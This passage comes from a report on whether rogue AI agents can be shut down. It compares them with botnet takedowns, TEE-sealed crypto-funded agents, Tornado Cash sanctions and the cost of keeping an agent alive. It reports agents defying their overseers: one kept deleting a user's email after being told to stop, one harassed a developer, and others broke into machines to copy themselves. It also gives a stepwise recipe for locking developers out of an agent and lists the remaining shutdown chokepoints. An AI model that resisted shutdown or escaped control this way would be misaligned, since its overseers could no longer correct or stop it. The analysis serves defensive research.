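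Emotet's removal module changed software on victims' computers without their permission, which goes beyond the ordinary police work of seizing a criminal's server. Hasherezade and Segura write that sending code through a botnet has always been contentious, even with good intentions, mainly for legal reasons.

The case for doing it is that most victims don't know they are infected, and their computers can be used to attack other people during the time it takes to find and warn them. The FBI also stressed in its application how little the Emotet file did. The file did not collect the contents of victims' files or messages, and it changed only what the criminals had installed.

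Critics can reply that police could not have tested the file on every type of computer it reached, which might include machines in hospitals or factories. The file also went to infected computers worldwide, although only a few countries had joined the operation. The FBI pointed out that foreign police had placed the file on the server, and said it wanted a warrant "out of an abundance of caution" in case a court considered the operation a joint one.

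German police justified redirecting the computers as a way to collect evidence. That justification fits recording the computers' addresses better than it fits removing the malware in April, which ended the infection but gathered no evidence. In May 2026, the German government put forward a bill that would provide a clearer legal basis. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026) would let federal police redirect harmful traffic and read, delete or alter data connected with an attack, without the knowledge of those affected.

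The bill would require police to undo their changes afterward where possible. They could enter a private system without consent, in a way that let them collect data, only if there was an urgent danger and they had a court order. In an emergency, senior officials could act first but would need a court's approval within three days. The order would have to identify the connection or device, which is hard for a botnet because police often learn which computers are infected only when those computers contact them. Police might not need such an order to use a file that deletes malware without collecting data.

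In June 2026, Dutch police removed malware and backdoors (hidden ways in) from 14,971 websites. They informed the owners and urged them to change their passwords, which police could not safely do for them. A site whose owner ignored the message could be infected again.

### Agents that depend on one company's model

An agent that can use only one company's model depends on that company much as an infected computer depended on Emotet's servers. It has to contact the company for each step, so the company can cut off every copy at once by refusing the requests.

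Getting authority should be much easier than it was with Emotet, where police needed legal orders in several countries because criminals controlled the servers. A model company controls its own servers and can usually refuse a customer without going to court.

A model company has more trouble telling which requests to refuse than police had telling which computers Emotet had infected. Only infected computers could communicate properly with Emotet's servers, so police could treat each successful connection as a sign of infection. A model company serves millions of legitimate customers, and a harmful agent's requests may look like theirs. If the company can't tell them apart, it has to choose between missing some harmful agents and cutting off innocent users.

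The comparison also fails if the agent can switch models. Each alternative provider is then like another address on Emotet's list, and all of them would have to refuse to serve the agent, just as the network operators all had to block the servers that police could not seize. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, was using several providers. An operator who loses access everywhere can still return with a new account or a stolen key, as Emotet's operators returned with new servers.

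In principle, a model company could go further than refusing and send a reply that tells the harness to cancel its timers and exit. Many harnesses would probably do so. But the company would then be changing software on a customer's computer without permission, which is what made the Emotet file controversial. It also could not do this to an agent that runs its own copy of a model, because such an agent, like a botnet whose infected machines pass orders directly to one another, has no central server to contact.

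## Botnets with no server to seize: Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Glupteba

Police could cut off Emotet because its infected computers took orders from a limited set of servers. The operators of three other botnets tried to avoid that weakness. Each day, Conficker calculated new addresses to contact. GameOver Zeus passed orders between infected computers, and Glupteba could look up a backup address in the Bitcoin blockchain. Defenders largely took Conficker and GameOver Zeus away from their operators, but needed help from dozens of organizations to do it. Glupteba shrank after Google acted against it in December 2021, but its operators were active again within a year.

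An infected computer, or bot, mostly sits idle once it stops getting orders. An AI agent may carry on with its task, so isolating it from its operator would not necessarily stop it.

### Conficker: 50,000 new addresses a day

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, which made it hard to remove.

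Every day, all the infected computers used a formula to turn the date into the same list of 250 meaningless domain names, then tried to connect to them. The operators knew the formula, so they could register one of the names in advance and leave new instructions there. Because the list changed daily, seizing the previous day's domain did not stop them from sending more instructions.

Once researchers had extracted the formula from the worm, they too could calculate the list of domain names for any future date. Registries, the organizations that run domains such as .com and .org, could then block the names before the operators bought them. Defenders could also register names themselves and point them to a sinkhole, a server that records which computers connect but sends them no commands.

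The operators still had the easier job, because the defenders had to block every name every day, about 91,000 a year, and the operators needed only one to work.

Buying all the names was too expensive to sustain. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* describes an earlier attempt by the security company FireEye against the Srizbi botnet. For several weeks FireEye registered every name that Srizbi's bots would look for, but it stopped as the costs mounted. A day later, unknown people had taken over the names and Srizbi was sending spam again. A registry can block a name without buying it, so the defenders needed the registries' help against Conficker.

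In late January 2009, Microsoft, registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, also took part. CircleID (2009) reports that ICANN's board supported blocking the domain names and assigned two staff members to the work, but that the operators still registered some names before the group could. In March, the group made two small errors, which the operators used to install a new version on part of the botnet.

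The new version generated 50,000 domain names a day, starting on April 1. The Conficker Working Group reported in 2010 that it had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries. SecurityWeek explains that the names fell under 103 country domains, such as .fr for France, and that most of the registries running them had no formal relationship with ICANN. Local laws were sometimes an obstacle too. ICANN's staff contacted the registry for each affected domain, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009).

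Blocking 50,000 names a day adds up to about 18 million names a year. InternetNews' *Conficker: Millions Hit, 300,000 Domains Blocked* quotes someone at Afilias, which supported 15 top-level domains, who expected the number of blocked names to pass one million over the year. That forecast may cover only the domains Afilias handled. Much of the work fell on registries that had nothing to do with the worm, and they had to keep doing it for as long as infected computers remained.

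The working group mostly kept Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet, which it considers its biggest success. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which blocking domain names could not prevent. On April 9, 2009, bots with the new version received a program, probably by this direct route, that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* notes that the last version removed itself in early May but left the direct route in place. The operators later abandoned the botnet.

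### Six years of cleanup

Cutting infected computers off from Conficker's operators did not remove the worm. Asghari and colleagues tracked infections in 62 countries using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million computers still had it.

Counting the infected computers was difficult because internet providers reassign addresses. In Germany a customer's address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven over a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses that appeared each hour. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast the numbers fell in different countries.

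Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after defenders began blocking the names, because the worm did not need orders to spread. After the peak, the number of bots in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_peak))

Here H is the number of bots at the peak, t is the time in weeks, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, so the number of bots fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 37 percent, a year. At that rate, a botnet takes about a year and a half to shrink by half. The decline ranged from about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries to more than 50 percent in the fastest.

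Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programs to speed up the cleanup. The programs typically told internet providers which of their customers had infected computers, and helped those customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found that countries with a program did not clean up measurably faster than the others (p = 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time). Only a handful of countries had such programs, so the test could have missed a modest effect, though a large one should have been visible. Most of Germany's response to Conficker also came before its center opened in 2010.

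Internet providers may have ignored the warnings because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Leaving the computers infected was risky because a computer with one infection is often vulnerable to others. About 15 percent of the internet addresses that contacted a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's records, though the overlap was 6 percent in a stricter day-by-day comparison.

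Software piracy mattered more than the national programs. Other things being equal, infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy rates as in countries with low ones. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software. Asghari and colleagues conclude that automatic updates and cleanups, which require no action from the owner, are among the strongest tools.

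### GameOver Zeus: orders passed from bot to bot

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011 and stole banking passwords. The FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Its operators also used it to spread CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom.

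GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer network, in which machines exchange information directly instead of through a central server. Each bot kept a list of some of the others, its peers, and regularly exchanged the latest instructions with them, so an order sent to a few machines eventually reached the rest. Switching off any one computer made little difference. The operators signed their orders with a secret cryptographic key, and bots rejected new orders without a valid signature, so defenders could not send them a command to stop.

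*SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) tested how well such networks resist disruption. It modeled a botnet as a graph, in which each computer is a point and each entry in its list of peers is an arrow to another computer. Defenders can redirect the arrows by getting bots to replace their peers' addresses with a sinkhole's. If defenders redirect enough arrows, the bots can no longer pass orders to one another.

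The team built prototypes of these attacks and tried them on live botnets. Kelihos and ZeroAccess had weaknesses that would probably have allowed a full takeover. Sality and GameOver Zeus were much more resilient. Sality's bots rated their peers by how reliably they answered, and it was hard to make them drop a highly rated one. GameOver Zeus's bots blocked any address that contacted them too often.

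GameOver Zeus had a fallback much like Conficker's. If a bot went without updates for a week and could not find its peers again, it tried domain names from a list of 1,000 that it generated each week. Rossow and colleagues concluded that attacks on the network would have only a temporary effect as long as such backups worked.

Resilient design only partly explains why these botnets lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived, even though it should have been fairly easy to disrupt. Some botnets may survive mainly because nobody has made the effort to stop them.

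The size of these networks was also hard to measure. Defenders could count bots by asking each one for its list of peers and then contacting those peers, or by joining the network and waiting for bots to contact them. In 24 hours, the first method found about 22,000 addresses for one version of Sality, and the second found about 912,000. For GameOver Zeus, the figures were 64,000 and 193,000. The first method misses many infected computers because they sit behind home routers or firewalls that block incoming connections. Defenders who relied on it could think they had nearly finished when most of the bots were still receiving commands.

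### The takeover of May 2014

The FBI's Pittsburgh office came across GameOver Zeus in June 2012 while investigating an infection at a small business. By the end of that year, its agents had decided to go after the botnet as well as the people running it. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* reports that the agents worked with about ten technical experts and needed more than a year of further preparation. They kept the plan secret so that the operators would not destroy evidence.

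Researchers had tried to take over the botnet before. One participant in the 2014 operation told Krebs on Security (2014) that the first attempt failed because the researchers did not know about the proxy nodes, infected computers that relayed data between the other bots and the operators. Bots that had lost their peers could still get orders through these nodes. The operators studied each attack and then strengthened the botnet.

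On May 30, 2014, the team began closing all the known routes together. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, explain how they did it:

- They replaced the entries in the bots' lists of peers with the addresses of their own machines.
- They did the same to the lists of proxy nodes. A bot switched to a new proxy only when it could no longer get through the old one, so the team also needed internet providers to help.
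- They calculated the fallback names and pointed them to a server of their own. Some registries volunteered to help, and others required a court order. The court also ordered internet providers to block connections to the names ending in .ru, Russia's domain.

Police from more than ten countries took part, and the security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike gave technical help. Once everything was in place, the investigators needed to control fewer than ten nodes in the network.

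Accounts differ on whether GameOver Zeus's operators fought the takeover. FBI agent Elliott Peterson told Motherboard that the botnet's leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, noticed it within an hour and fought the team for control for four or five hours. Krebs on Security's source, who spoke anonymously a few days after the takeover, was surprised that the operators had not resisted, but may not have seen the resistance. The source also said that the team could not see the whole botnet or tell exactly when it had gained control, and had to judge its success by whether anything changed over time.

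The takeover held. In July, the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the court-authorized server, and that infections had fallen by 31 percent (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). Peterson put the number of bots at about 300,000 when the FBI took control and about 30,000 just over a year later.

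That is a fall of roughly 90 percent, far faster than Conficker's. GameOver Zeus did not spread by itself, so its operators had to keep sending spam to infect new computers. After they lost control, one security company counted no new infections. The FBI also shared the victims' internet addresses so that providers and others could help them remove the malware. People probably had more reason to act against a program that emptied bank accounts. Unlike the police who took over Emotet, the FBI did not send the bots a file to remove the malware.

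Asghari and colleagues were more cautious about the result. In 2015 they described the operation as "more a tug of war" than a final takedown, because bots in a sinkhole remain available to any attacker who finds a way to reconnect with them.

A US grand jury indicted Bogachev, who lived in Russia, on 14 counts, and the United States offered $3 million for help in catching him. He was still free in August 2015 and appears not to have been arrested since.

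### Glupteba: a backup address in the blockchain

Glupteba stole passwords from Windows computers, mined cryptocurrency on them, and routed other people's internet traffic through them. Its bots normally received commands from ordinary servers. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* explains that if those servers stopped responding, a bot could look up the latest Bitcoin transaction from one of three accounts. The transaction contained the encrypted domain name of a new server.

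A blockchain is a public record of transactions copied across many independent computers. A court can order a registry to cancel a domain name, but it has no comparable way to remove a transaction from every copy of the Bitcoin blockchain. Defenders also couldn't post a false address, because publishing from an account requires its secret key.

Google's researchers found the decryption keys inside the malware, however, so defenders could read the notes and learn each new address as soon as the bots did. The address was an ordinary domain name that led to an ordinary server, and a registry or hosting company could block either one. The blockchain made it easy for the operators to announce a replacement server, but it didn't protect that server. The operators can publish another address whenever they lose one, so defenders have to keep blocking new ones.

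In December 2021, Google worked with Cloudflare and other internet companies to take down Glupteba's servers and put warning pages in front of its domains. It also sued two people in Russia whom it accused of running the botnet. Over the previous year, it had removed about 63 million Google Docs that had helped spread the malware, along with 1,183 Google accounts and 908 cloud projects. Google warned that the operators would probably try to regain control using the Bitcoin backup.

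In November 2022, Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78 percent in a year. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as owners cleaned or replaced their machines. But an active botnet usually offsets those losses by infecting new computers, so Google's action probably accounts for much of the decline. Google had won its lawsuit by default after the judge found that the defendants had tried to mislead the court.

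Google acknowledged that the operators had resumed activity on some platforms outside its control and on internet-connected devices. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found Glupteba infecting devices worldwide again from December 2022. By late 2023, a new campaign had reached organizations in at least 11 countries, and the malware could install a component that ran before Windows started, which made it harder to detect and remove.

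A newer botnet, Kimwolf, has reportedly used names registered on Ethereum, another blockchain, to direct its bots to their servers. An Ethereum name works somewhat like a domain name, but whoever holds a secret key decides where it points, and there is no registry that a court can order to change it.

In March 2026, US authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that investigators used warrants to seize US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. Together the four botnets controlled more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. CyberScoop reports that they launched more than 300,000 attacks, mostly attempts to knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic.

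Those warrants could not have removed a name from Ethereum. An operator who kept the key could point the name at a new server, as Glupteba's operators could with a Bitcoin transaction. According to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, police in Canada and Germany moved against the suspected operators at the same time. This matters because police who find the operators may also find their keys, and could then redirect the bots themselves.

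### Why an agent might continue without orders

Defenders dealt with all these botnets mainly by cutting their communications. They could leave the malware on hundreds of thousands of computers because, as Asghari and colleagues put it, bots in a sinkhole "basically remain waiting" for their attackers. A waiting bot can still do some harm, as Conficker did by spreading, but it does only what it was already programmed to do.

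An agent does not need an order for each action, because its model chooses the next step toward a goal that the operator may have set days earlier. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, set its own reminders, so it would probably have kept submitting code and writing posts without a connection to its operator. Cutting that connection could have made things worse, since the operator was the person best placed to stop the agent.

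Agents can also find new ways to communicate. A bot has only the backup routes that its programmers gave it, so researchers could work out Conficker's addresses in advance. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been using as a message board, the agents set up another board within days, in a place that nobody could have predicted by reading the harness's code.

Bots are also more predictable than agents in whose orders they follow. Most of the botnets that Rossow and colleagues studied accepted only signed orders, whereas an agent acts on text and may not reliably check who wrote it. Outsiders might therefore be able to persuade an agent to stop, like the agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. But this approach is unreliable, since Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop.

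The GameOver Zeus operation is still a useful model for stopping agents. The team succeeded after it had mapped every route between the bots and their operators and could close all of those routes at once. An agent might have accounts with several model companies, copies of its files in different places, and credentials for dozens of services. If defenders remove these one at a time, the agent can use the rest to replace them.

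However, a botnet of agents would be much harder to build than an ordinary one. A bot is a small program that can run unnoticed on a router or a web camera. A capable model needs far more memory, so an agent that carried its own copy of the model would have to infect powerful machines, which are far fewer and whose owners are more likely to notice that something is using them. An agent without its own copy would still depend on a company that provides the model.

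This protects against large numbers of highly capable agents more than against small or weak ones. A harness takes up little space, so it could run on an ordinary infected computer and use a stolen API key to call a paid model. Smaller models already fit on a good home computer. Infected routers and cameras could also relay an agent's traffic, which would make its host machine harder to find. An operator who needs powerful hardware can rent it through decentralized compute marketplaces instead of infecting other people's machines.

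## Agents on decentralized compute and in sealed hardware

Some developers build agents meant to keep running even if the developers themselves want to stop them. They seal the agent's keys inside a processor, give the agent a cryptocurrency wallet and let it rent its own machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that gets and spends what it needs to keep running, without continuing human involvement, and concludes that no agent fully meets this definition yet. The best-known attempts each relied on at least one company that could have switched them off or cut off their income. But sealed hardware makes it much harder for outsiders to read an agent's memory, change its instructions or take its money.

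### How developers assemble one

The central part is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. When a program starts in a TEE, the processor computes a hash of the code, a short string that changes if even one character of the code changes. It then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. Anyone can compare the signed hash with the hash of the published code, which proves which code is running but not that the code is safe. This check is called remote attestation, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes it as the defining capability of a TEE.

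A developer typically goes through these steps:

1. Publish the harness's code and load it into a TEE on a rented machine.
2. Have the code generate the key to a cryptocurrency wallet inside the TEE. Whoever has the key controls the money, and no human ever sees it.
3. Have the code set new passwords for the agent's email and social media accounts, so that the developer can no longer log in.
4. Let the agent pay for its machine and its model from the wallet. A decentralized marketplace will lease a machine to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency.
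5. Put the rules for spending or updates in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. If the developer builds in no way to change the contract, nobody can change it later.

The model requires too much computation to run on a blockchain, where every participating computer would have to repeat every calculation. The agent therefore always needs an ordinary machine, and neither a TEE nor a wallet prevents that machine's owner from turning it off. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an agent pay for things without human approval, but that the agent still depends on whoever runs its servers or model.

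### Why builders want agents that nobody can stop

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) examines why people build these agents. It draws on interviews with 13 developers, founders and researchers, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, and on ten public talks, most from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain.

The main motive was distrust of other people. Many of these agents manage money or issue tokens that investors buy, and a developer who holds the agent's key can sell everything and disappear. One interviewee said people trust these agents because the agents hold the private keys, so no human can dump the tokens. Others did not want a company to be able to edit or censor an agent. *The Future of Crypto x AI*, a blog post from Oasis, which builds TEE software, also argues that most agents are risky because humans control them.

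From this point of view, a kill switch is a security flaw because investors have to trust whoever holds it, and the purpose of the design was to avoid needing that trust.

Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in hardware that guarantees nobody tampers with an agent, because the agent relies on a language model that makes mistakes and that strangers can manipulate. In one experiment, people spammed an agent's social media feed with posts about someone else's token until the agent treated the token as its own. The operator of an ordinary server could correct the agent's memory or turn it off, but if the developer has given up that power, the error remains.

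Some interviewees wanted to restore some control, for example through human "counselors" who could veto high-risk actions. One said most agents today collapse "when you cut off data feeds or API access". Another said their team remained legally responsible for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running. The sample was small and consisted mostly of people who build or fund this technology, so the study is better evidence of their motives than of how well their agents would resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

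### Four agents and the companies behind them

Spore.fun was an experiment in which agents had to pay for their own computing. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a marketplace for machines with TEEs, launched it in December 2024. Each agent created a cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid Phala's rental fees from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring. An agent that missed this target within a set period, for example 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

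*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the project for four months, using 17,214 posts by the original agent, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The others apparently failed because they lacked money, not because any authority ordered them to stop.

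Sources disagree on whether the developers could have stopped the agents. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that even the original developers could not. But in their own 2025 study, they reported that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent at will. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* also described adding a kill switch that stopped the TEE server from running an agent if the value of its token fell for two weeks. The 2025 accounts are more convincing because they come from people who worked on the system.

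Freysa, launched in November 2024, was an agent that guarded a pool of prize money while the public tried to talk it into handing the money over. People succeeded several times, and by February 2025 the project had paid out more than $103,000 across its challenges. According to onchainlu's *Freysa*, a commentator's review from that month, the agent had sole control of its keys between updates, and a set number of committee members had to approve each update. But its TEEs were Nitro Enclaves, which run on Amazon's cloud, and humans paid for its access to a model. Amazon also signs the attestation that an enclave is intact, as 0xfreysa's *TEE Agent* explains, and it could have suspended the account like any other customer's.

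Such a suspension could make the agent's money permanently inaccessible to everyone if the wallet key exists only inside one TEE and the owner shuts down the machine without warning. That would stop the agent from spending the money, but would also prevent any victims from getting it back.

A third agent, tee_hee_he, had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how its makers locked themselves out. The password came from inside the TEE, and the account used an email address that nobody could recover without its password. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a timed-release recovery window, which meant the lockout kept developers from acting as the agent only until the run ended. This seems a sensible compromise for an experiment, because people can trust that nobody is secretly controlling the agent, and its makers do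 not lose the account forever.

Conway Research's *Automaton*, the most commercial of the four, describes software that creates a wallet when it first starts, switches to a cheaper model as its balance falls, and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway Research calls the software sovereign, but it runs on the company's own cloud service, which also supplies models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

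| Agent | What no single company controlled | What ran through one company |
|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Wallets and tokens on the Solana blockchain | Phala's marketplace; the developers' kill switch; the audience on X |
| Freysa | Wallet keys; updates, which needed several people's approval | Amazon's machines and attestation |
| tee_hee_he | An Ethereum wallet | The X account; Intel's TEE; Phala's machines |
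| Automaton | An Ethereum wallet | Conway's machines and access to models |

In all four, the wallet was the most independent part and the computing was the least.

### What could still stop such an agent

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong offer a theory of why agents like these may become hard to stop. They divide what such an agent depends on into six layers: physical networks, internet protocols, the blockchain, the compute marketplace, the TEE and the agent's own software. They use "infrastructural hardness" to mean how strongly these layers resist intervention. At the highest levels of hardness, no single party can end the agent, and they call this condition "infrastructural sovereignty".

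They also argue that accountability disappears. A cable company is not responsible for what happens on a blockchain, and a machine owner cannot see what runs inside a TEE, so each can reasonably say that someone else is accountable. Courts and regulators may then find nobody who can carry out an order aimed at a particular agent.

The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It is more persuasive about responsibility than about shutdown, because someone who can't see inside a TEE can still disconnect it. The paper acknowledges that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. Each extra layer can therefore make the agent harder to inspect while adding another dependency that could fail.

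**The machine's owner** can end the lease or cut the power. But the owner probably doesn't know that a sealed program is doing harm, so someone first has to trace the agent to that machine. The shutdown may also be temporary, because an agent with money and a saved copy of its memory may be able to lease another machine. Some agents may also learn to copy themselves before anyone acts.

**The key manager** can make it much harder for an agent to move to a new TEE. The agent needs its old keys there, and some developers use a key manager that releases keys only to approved code. An interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* said that one person, a group or a blockchain vote can set the rules. Whoever sets them may be able to refuse the agent its keys, or approve an update that includes an instruction to stop.

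**The chip maker** cannot access a TEE remotely, but it can revoke a chip's certificate. The agent would keep running but would fail any later attestation check, so a key manager might refuse to give it keys after a restart, and services that require attestation would reject it. The chip maker does not know which chips are running harmful agents, and revoking a whole series of processors would affect many innocent users.

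Police who seize the machine may also be able to break the hardware's protection. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD TEEs, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Such an attack could let investigators take control of an agent's wallet, but it could also let a dishonest machine owner steal the agent's funds, which gives builders a reason to prefer owners they know.

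**The model provider** can refuse requests if the agent calls a remote model. This works less well when the provider knows nothing about its customers. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. Venice could block a wallet, but the agent could pay from a new one.

**Exchanges and currency issuers** matter because compute providers may not accept a token that an agent has invented, so the agent has to sell it for something they do accept. This is often a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the value of the dollar. Circle issues USDC, one of the largest stablecoins, and can freeze the USDC in any wallet. Automaton had its money in USDC when Blockworks' *Thursday links* reported its balance. Bitcoin and Ethereum's own currency have no issuer who can freeze them, but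 an exchange can still refuse to trade with a known wallet.

**Web addresses and social media accounts** are easy to take away. A registrar can cancel a domain name, and X can suspend an account or limit how often it posts. Neither action ends a process in a TEE. But Spore.fun's agents paid their rent by attracting buyers on X, so a suspension could have made them run out of money.

None of these people can easily confirm that a shutdown worked. Attestation can show that certain code is running in one place, but not that it is running nowhere else. A developer at a decentralized cloud company told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove an agent has been shut down for good.

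### How long the money lasts

If defenders cannot reach the machine, they may have to wait until the agent can no longer pay for it. The time this takes depends on how quickly the agent loses money:

time left = balance ÷ (hourly costs − hourly income)

An agent that has $5,000, earns nothing and pays $2.50 an hour for one powerful graphics processor (GPU) can run for 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. If it earns $1.50 an hour, it can run for 5,000 hours, or about 208 days. If it earns $2.50 an hour, it never runs out of money. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding once its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

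One GPU may not be enough, because a strong open-weight model can need about 500 gigabytes for its weights. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Seven could hold the weights, but a server usually has eight, which would leave 140 gigabytes for the model's working memory. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the server would cost $20 an hour, and $5,000 would pay for just over ten days.

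The table applies both prices to money that real agents have held or received, assuming no further income.

| Balance | One GPU, $2.50 an hour | Eight GPUs, $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, $42.17 | 17 hours | 2 hours |
| Example, $5,000 | 83 days | 10 days |
| Gift to Truth Terminal, $50,000 | 2.3 years | 104 days |
| Original Spore.fun agent, $114,072 | 5.2 years | 238 days |

One weakness of waiting for an agent to run out of money is that anyone can send money to its wallet. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that asked for money on X, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Spore.fun's figure may be too optimistic, because part of the balance may have been in the agent's own token, whose price would probably fall if the agent sold a lot of it.

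Earning a steady income is harder than receiving a gift. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and cited a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects. Agents have become much more capable since that test. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find fraud more profitable than legal work.

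An agent that only has to run a harness can last far longer, because a small server costs perhaps $5 a month and the agent can buy model calls when it needs them. It could sit idle for weeks, spending almost nothing, and then resume its task.

Blockchains give defenders one advantage, since anyone can see a known wallet's balance and payments. Defenders can estimate when the money will run out, and payments to a marketplace may help them find the machine. Traders have already tracked agents' wallets this way. Their automated "snipers" watched the wallets that paid for new Spore.fun tokens and bought up the supply as soon as each token appeared, which wiped out the first generation of offspring.

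### Does the marketplace have enough hardware?

A large marketplace can easily supply one server with eight GPUs. io.net, for example, combines GPUs from independent owners and offers to run models for customers. But the total number of GPUs on a marketplace is a poor guide to how many strong agents it could host. Eight gaming computers in eight homes may have enough combined memory for a model, but its parts exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are far too slow for the model to run well.

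Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with training, which is inefficient when the work is spread over distant, uneven machines. It also notes that training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. An agent could therefore rent enough hardware to run a strong model long before it could rent enough to train one.

Phala found that large models ran at close to full speed inside GPU TEEs when the inputs were long, though it sells this service and so has an interest in the result.

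In practice, an agent with a strong model needs a data-center server, preferably one that supports TEEs. These servers have far fewer owners than the word "decentralized" suggests, and many of the owners are businesses with an address and a bank account. Authorities could plausibly contact the main ones. An agent with a small model can run on many more machines, including ordinary home computers.

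### Tornado Cash: sanctions on a program without an owner

The closest legal precedent is the case of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that involves no AI. It mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020, its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

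GitHub soon removed the project's code, the project's website went offline, and Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the sanctioned addresses. The contracts kept running because thousands of computers held copies and nobody could turn the contracts off. People who knew how could still use them without the website.

The sanctions did affect the blockchain itself. At times in late 2022, more than half of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out transactions with the sanctioned addresses. This delayed those transactions but did not block them, because other services still included them. These omissions also weaken a claim in *Sovereign Agents* that the people who process transactions cannot exclude particular contracts without breaking the blockchain's rules. They can exclude them within the rules, but nearly all of them must do so to block a transaction for good.

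In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law let it block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court held that contracts nobody can change or control are not property, because nobody can own them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another on one of three charges in August 2025, but neither conviction stopped the contracts.

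The ruling would probably protect an agent's unchangeable smart contracts in the same way, but it offers much less guidance on the rest of the agent. A rented server and a company that sells model access clearly have owners. The money in the agent's wallet is also property, but if no person controls the key and the agent has no legal standing, it is unclear who owns the money and whether a foreigner has an interest in it.

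An agent is also easier to cut off from computing resources than Tornado Cash. Users of Tornado Cash's contracts pay the fees for their own transactions, so the program costs nothing to keep available, even if it sits unused for years. An agent has to keep finding someone who will rent it a machine. If sanctions made it illegal to rent machines to a particular wallet, law-abiding owners would have a strong reason to refuse, though the agent could try to hide its identity with a new wallet or find an owner in a country that ignores the sanctions.

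## Agents that copy themselves: what replication tests show

An agent that can copy itself may be running somewhere new before anyone removes it from its old machine. Shutting it down then depends on whether defenders can remove copies faster than the copies multiply. In 2026 tests, AI agents broke into poorly protected machines, installed a model there and started it, often within an hour. But the testers had prepared those machines, and nobody knows how often an agent could find a machine to copy itself to on the open internet.

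### Early tests of separate skills

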